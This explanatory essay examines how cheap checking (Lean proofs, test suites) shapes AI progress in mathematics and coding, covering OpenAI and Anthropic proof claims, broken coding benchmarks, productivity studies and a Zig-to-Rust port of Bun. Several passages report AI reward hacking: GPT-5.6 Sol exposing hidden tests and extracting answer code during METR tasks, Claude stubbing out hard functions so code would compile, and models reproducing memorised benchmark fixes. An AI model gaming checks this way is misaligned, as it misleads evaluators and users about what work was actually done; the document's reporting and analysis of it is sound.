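Research proofs are harder to grade than Olympiad proofs because few people know the subject. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

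### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that gets thinner and faster while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but the question remained open for a fluid with no outside force.

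About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could exchange messages and run code, worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. It also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

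The contrast between 88 hours and 90 years exaggerates what the agents did on their own. They could read a stored copy of the internet, which included decades of work on the problem, and OpenAI staff passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumours were about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used AI to solve a version of the Euler problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in its coding tool. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release.

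The Lean check greatly improved the claim's reception. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, and nobody could have refereed it properly in a few days. Yet three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review.

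OpenAI's next Millennium claim was less well received. In October it said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. Until then, outsiders cannot check it.

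### Does the Lean proof match the paper?

Lean checks that a proof establishes a specific formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement matches the theorem they intended, and Lean's conventions can lead to mistakes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can easily write a formal statement that is false or much easier to prove than the intended theorem.

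Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, because the statement may fill a page while the proof fills thousands. But the reader also has to check the definitions the statement relies on, and check that the proof adds no new axioms and never uses "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap in the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) adds that a Lean proof may depend on a particular version of its library, which makes it harder for others to repeat the check.

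Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, in which a user gave ChatGPT a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When the user asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the result did not confirm the original proof.

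Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a solution's derivatives up to order *m* using derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 5, so it assumes more and does not establish the lemma as printed. Both proofs break the input into waves and add up their contributions, which shrink like 1/*k*³ in the paper and 1/*k*⁴ in Lean as the frequency *k* grows. Both sums are finite because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The paper and the Lean proof also differ on an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, in both the bound and the argument for it.

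None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. This matters most to mathematicians who want to build on the work, because they can rely on the final theorem but have to check any lemma they borrow from the paper.

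The researchers also argue that no automatic method can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether a program halts. That result doesn't establish how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong, and the researchers' few hand-picked examples can't provide a rate either.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. They form 372 families of related results, and a family can include several proofs of the same result. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly every result came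 from a single agent answering a single prompt.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote of the second, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed these results and that the independent advisory group consulted by OpenAI had not endorsed them.

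OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, or roughly eleven for each published family. The three-hour average excludes failed attempts. If each of those also took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per family, which is still very little time for research mathematics.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* reports, from the repository's description, that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results. The results are at different stages of verification, according to the repository. OpenAI said some results without Lean proofs could contain problems, which it promised to fix quickly, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

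Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. Only 17 of the 722 manuscripts were changed, but one day is far too short to find the errors in hundreds of research papers.

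When most attempts fail, even a low false-positive rate lets many wrong proofs through. As an invented example, if 3,700 of the 4,000 attempts had produced flawed proofs and the screening before publication missed 2% of them, OpenAI would have published 74 wrong proofs. The prompt also seems likely to encourage false claims. thezvi quotes an instruction in it that, even when a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full ...".

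A result may lack a Lean proof because OpenAI hasn't obtained one yet, or because the attempt to write one exposed a gap in the argument. OpenAI says it will add more proofs as it obtains them. If it published a list of failed attempts, referees would know which results to check first.

### Is the result new, and does it matter?

Lean cannot detect that someone has already proved a theorem. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that the model had in fact found ten existing papers. This literature search was useful, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

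A similar complaint arose in August 2026, after OpenAI had published ten results with Lean proofs, including solutions to two Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI system produced the arguments and that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI's press release had claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. The proofs can be correct and still deserve less credit than OpenAI gave them.

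A formal proof also doesn't show whether anybody needed the result. thezvi's round-up of the October release includes faster methods for multiplying matrices and whole numbers, but neither has yet proved useful in practice. The methods save work only as the inputs grow, and no one has identified a realistic size at which they are faster. They may still be important, since theorists care about such limits for their own sake, but judging their importance takes someone who knows the field.

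### Proofs that nobody understands

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that controls how far the count of prime numbers differs from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported checking the statement, but the newspaper's other article is better evidence because it quotes the certificate. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told The New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was right.

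Alpöge does not fully understand the proof himself. He chose the general approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me" and warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". The code compiles, though he later admitted that it "is full of garbage". Until recently, people would hardly have accepted a proof that its own author did not fully understand, because the only way to check a proof was to follow it.

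How much is lost when nobody can follow a proof depends on the theorem. Hardly any mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and many published results already assumed it. A certified proof is valuable because it establishes those results, but it doesn't provide the new ideas people had hoped for. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said. A correct disproof of something most experts believed would be valuable even if nobody could follow it. In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems.

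Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, though he also thinks that understanding is the point of mathematics. In his view, Alpöge had found the proof, as someone might find a book in a library of every possible book, and other people could now start working out what it says. The unread version is enormous, and Calegari's view seems right to me only if someone does that work.

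### Refereeing as the new limit

Alpöge says his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he has not released. Reading them at ten pages per working day would take about a century. Few AI proofs are nearly that long, but the October release alone gave mathematicians hundreds of papers to referee at once. Programmers similarly now face more AI-written code than they can review.

How much AI has sped up mathematics depends on when a result counts as finished. For some well-defined problems, the time needed to find a proof has fallen from decades to days or hours. The time other mathematicians need to understand a proof, connect it to earlier work and use it has not fallen nearly as much, and there is no good measure of how long this takes for AI results.

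A Lean proof spares a referee the most tedious part of the job, looking for a false step. The referee still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, search for earlier work, judge the result's importance and ask for a readable explanation. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

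Some mathematicians object to how the companies release the rest. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics described the release of more than 700 files at once as a show of power rather than scholarship. The group asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI, and Tao shared its statement. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted took a milder position. It had urged companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Prompt publication lets outsiders start checking sooner, but it also adds to the results waiting to be checked.

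Companies can make checking easier by releasing everything a referee needs. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force, the case that OpenAI's proof had left open. They left out a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else can fully check the result until they release it.

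The Clay Mathematics Institute still considers a solution for its prizes only after it has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance among mathematicians.

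## How much has AI sped up coding, and what do passing tests prove?

Checking code by running tests takes almost as little effort as checking a proof with Lean. AI coding tools have improved very quickly, but estimates of their effect on programmers range from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as much activity. Some of this variation comes from newer tools, and much of the rest comes from whether researchers count code written, code that passes tests, code that other programmers accept, or software that reaches users.

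### What a test suite can show

A test suite for a sorting function might check that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, returns an empty list unchanged, and handles repeated numbers. Passing these tests shows that the function works on those lists. A formal proof could show that for every possible list, the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

A test suite usually can't try every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in a hundred billion of them. With random tests, we can at least calculate how likely a faulty program is to pass. If a program fails on a share *d* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*, so a program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time.

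Programmers usually test the cases they think are most likely to go wrong, rather than cases chosen at random. This catches more bugs per test, but it misses the bugs nobody thought of, and no formula gives the chance that such bugs remain.

### How the coding benchmarks rose and failed

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses tests to grade AI models on problems from 12 open-source Python projects. (SWE-bench Lite, used in the repeated-sampling experiments described earlier, is a subset of it.) Each problem is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that the project has already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

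The change must then pass two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else.

The tests come from the pull request, or set of proposed changes, that resolved the issue. They only had to work for the fix in that pull request, so they can easily reject a different fix that is just as good. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability.

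The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

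One set of tests, for example, loads a function called "get_annotation". The description never uses that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails immediately. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. To score higher, it would have to guess the tests' unstated requirements or have learned them beforehand. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

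OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but not tests that accept wrong code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

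In this audit, the engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main fault for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, sometimes because the tests required the exact class names in the original code. It makes sense that this range is lower than the engineers' overall figure, since it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

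If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% means the model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, and copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

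Even so, broken tasks can't explain most of the rise. If the best early model had failed every broken task and the best later one had passed them all, the score on the 70% of tasks that were sound would still have risen from 33% to 72%. Copied or memorised answers could also have inflated that rise, but the audit doesn't show by how much.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Models sometimes pass tests without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this so often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability.

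METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. It uses the results to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that length means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

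METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used code concealed in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its usual setup. The result depended mostly on how METR treated those attempts.

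| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have done them all. The true figure is probably between the two resulting estimates, which differ by a factor of more than 20. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

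### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass its tests without gaming them and still not be something a project wants. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They also reviewed human-written ones, which let METR adjust for maintainers sometimes rejecting good work.

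Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. daily.dev's summary of the study puts their acceptance rate 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average. Some rejected changes were badly written, and others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors the tests had missed, which suggests that the tests did not reliably tell working code from broken code.

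The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one try, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the code. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the agents could do.

SWE-bench Verified's tests thus rejected too many correct solutions on some problems and accepted too many incorrect ones on others. The first error lowers a model's score and the second raises it, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

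### Do programmers get more done?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. A follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR also thought the estimates were unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the experiment. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the follow-up understated the gain.

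*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain, based on records of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (code changes added to the project) per engineer within a year. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

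The researchers credit AI with only part of that. They estimate a gain of about 1.5 times, based on comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. A small part of the gain came when a developer first used AI. The rest built up over months of use, although productive developers may simply use AI more. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows over time.

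The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. The number of working days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that none of this shows the extra code was worth writing.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance. He and colleagues think this difference may help reconcile their result with the slowdown METR found in mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the cause of the larger gain.

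### Review becomes the limit

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the total number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests without human review therefore grew roughly ninefold.

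Reviewers were still doing careful work, but it didn't keep up with the growing number of pull requests. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, even though the number rose from about 39 to 65 for every 100 pull requests at the start. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size.

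Thinner review doesn't seem to have caused an immediate drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these crude measures miss bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to change in two years. The company got past the limit on human review largely by doing without human review, and the resulting problems may take years to appear.

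Reviewers elsewhere are also turning to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that only 1% of the developers studied had no experience of AI review, and 79% had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Interviews suggested that developers were adopting AI review because of the growing volume of pull requests. An AI reviewer can read all the code, but its approval can still be wrong, unlike a proof checker's.

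### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further, to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They looked at autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For a developer who used all three, the estimated increases were:

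| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The study's headline figure, a 180% increase in coding activity, is measured in commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human work that AI has sped up less, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They quantify this with an "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

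A simplified version with one stage shows what that means. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort needed to turn it into a product, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the first term shrinks to zero while the second stays the same. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, and the researchers' own model has several stages. But this simpler version explains how an enormous increase in code can produce a modest increase in releases, and why further progress in writing code might add little unless the other stages speed up too.

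The study also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the study's data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which nobody needs an app store to find.

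### Porting Bun

Translating existing software avoids several of these bottlenecks. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and wrote it in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

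The new program was meant to do what the old one already did, so nobody had to decide how it should behave. Bun also had a test suite with about a million assertions, or individual checks. The tests were in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on the Rust version without translation.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, many copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the translated code worked at first. After Sumner split it into separate parts, the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) found about 16,000 errors. Sixty-four copies of Claude divided the errors among themselves, then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen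 from 972 to 23. By the end, all tests passed on all six versions of Bun for different operating systems and processors.

The compiler alone was an easy check to satisfy. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewers, which were also copies of Claude, to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

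Each reviewer saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for faults. One found code that handed a piece of memory to another library to close later, but also freed it immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code had compiled without errors. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Because there were more than a million new lines, he relied on tests and AI review for most of the checking.

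Memory errors like that one were the reason for the port. The Zig version kept having them, even though its developers ran the tests on every change with a tool that detects memory errors, and fed the program random inputs around the clock. Rust's compiler rules out many such errors in every possible run, which no number of tests could do. This is a limited kind of proof, and it doesn't cover code marked "unsafe". Sumner left some unsafe code in the port to stay close to the original, and planned to reduce it later.

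Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, when the latest official release was 1.3.14.

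## Is checking the cause, or do data, money and measurement explain the gap?

Bun was easy to port partly for reasons other than its tests. Claude's training data presumably included years of public Rust code, Sumner worked for the company that makes Claude, and nobody had to run a laboratory experiment. Mathematics and coding in general share some of these advantages, and each could explain rapid progress even if checking played no part.

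Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, attributes most of the gap to checking. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his comparison of a paid coding agent, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour, with ChatGPT's free voice mode, which gets simple questions wrong. Like Wei, he thinks tasks that are easier to verify are easier to automate. But the free voice mode also runs on an outdated model, so someone who had tried only that version would have seen little progress in any field.

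### The rival explanations

Mathematicians and programmers have published vast numbers of worked examples, such as textbook exercises with solutions and bug reports alongside the code that fixed them. Lawyers and philosophers have also published an enormous amount, so the quantity of text is a weak explanation for the gap, but their fields lack examples with agreed answers. Agreed answers can also be used to check new answers to the same problems, which makes the effect of data hard to separate from the effect of checking. Checkers can also help produce data, as they did for the puzzles of He, Weir and colleagues.

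Some of the data advantage doesn't come from checking, though. Programmers often publish a project's whole history, including mistakes and discussion of them, whereas law firms keep their drafts confidential. A model might therefore learn more about coding than about law even if nobody had ever written a test.

Money explains AI's progress in coding better than its progress in mathematics. Companies pay well for software, but hardly anyone pays for theorems, and AI has improved at both. Law and finance are also lucrative, yet AI still does badly on realistic tests of them. On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long tasks in 11 fields it chose because it expects AI to earn its first large revenues there. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% overall. Every model scored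 zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, so money is already going into these fields, though it may not have had time to take effect. The tasks are also hard for reasons besides checking. One finance task has the model search about 2,000 files for the facts behind the purchase of a snack company, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

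The need for physical experiments explains some slow progress. A biologist must wait three weeks for cells to grow, however fast an AI system proposes hypotheses. But this doesn't explain slow progress in law and banking, where people do most of their work at a desk, as programmers do.

| Field | Cheap check | Direct commercial value | Needs experiments | Public examples with agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
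| Pure mathematics | Yes, for formal proofs and known answers | Low | No | Many |
| Coding | Yes, as far as the tests go | High | No | Many |
| Corporate law and finance | For some parts of the work | High | No | Some |
| Laboratory biology | Rarely | High | Yes | Some |
| Philosophy | Only for the logic | Low | No | Few |

AI has advanced fastest in the fields in the top two rows. Commercial value and experiments don't match that pattern well. Easy checks and agreed answers both match it, but they occur together so consistently that comparing fields can't show which matters more.

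### Why philosophy is a useful comparison

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people can do it by reasoning, without new observations. Nobody needs an experiment to work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose between boxes when someone has already predicted the choice. The blogger therefore expects AI progress in philosophy to be quick if it comes at all, but considers the lack of verifiable answers the biggest obstacle.

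Philosophy and pure mathematics both require little more than time, colleagues and something to write on. If not needing a laboratory were enough for fast progress, AI should have transformed both fields.

Data and money could still account for the difference. A developer can collect thousands of mathematics problems with undisputed answers, but would struggle to find a hundred difficult ethics problems with undisputed answers. AI companies have also chosen to spend heavily on mathematics. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and there is no known effort of that size on free will. The ease of checking proofs probably influenced that choice, since a company can announce a proof that mathematicians will accept within days, while philosophers would dispute a new theory of free will.

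It is also unclear how far behind philosophy is. One reader, Bentham's Bulldog, has the impression that current models are worse at it than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. If models had improved at philosophy as much as at mathematics over the past two years, no existing score would show it.

### Two attempts to automate AI research

AI research allows a closer comparison, because two groups gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, very different kinds of question. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes agents that try to correct bad behaviour in other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests, and measured each with three to five benchmarks.

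Five agents worked on each failure at once for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and get back a score. For each benchmark, the scoring program computed how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

It then combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5, while one that closes 90% of it on two and none on the third scores 0. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score above 0.

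For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

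The scores also didn't reflect that the trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A safeguard was supposed to reject methods that damaged general ability, but its tests were so small that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out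 of 6, both of which meant rejection.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Their first hypotheses resembled those the original researchers started with, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, citing many of the faults that human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the model failed in much the same way.

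A score was far from the only difference between the two projects.

| | Ten alignment failures | Two open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for success | Improve on an untrained small model | Write a paper worthy of a leading conference |
| Feedback | A number after each half-hour of training | Written AI reviews, then a human verdict |
| Attempts | Roughly 150 scored methods per failure | One paper per question |
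| Originality | Optional | Required |
| Who decided what to measure | The human researchers | The agent |
| Software | Built for the job, with shared notes and a leaderboard | General-purpose, with a bug that repeatedly wiped the agent's working memory |

The standard for success alone could explain much of the contrast. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed followed one existing approach, and a conference reviewer would probably have rejected those as unoriginal. Choosing what to measure is also a large part of research, and people had done that before these agents started.

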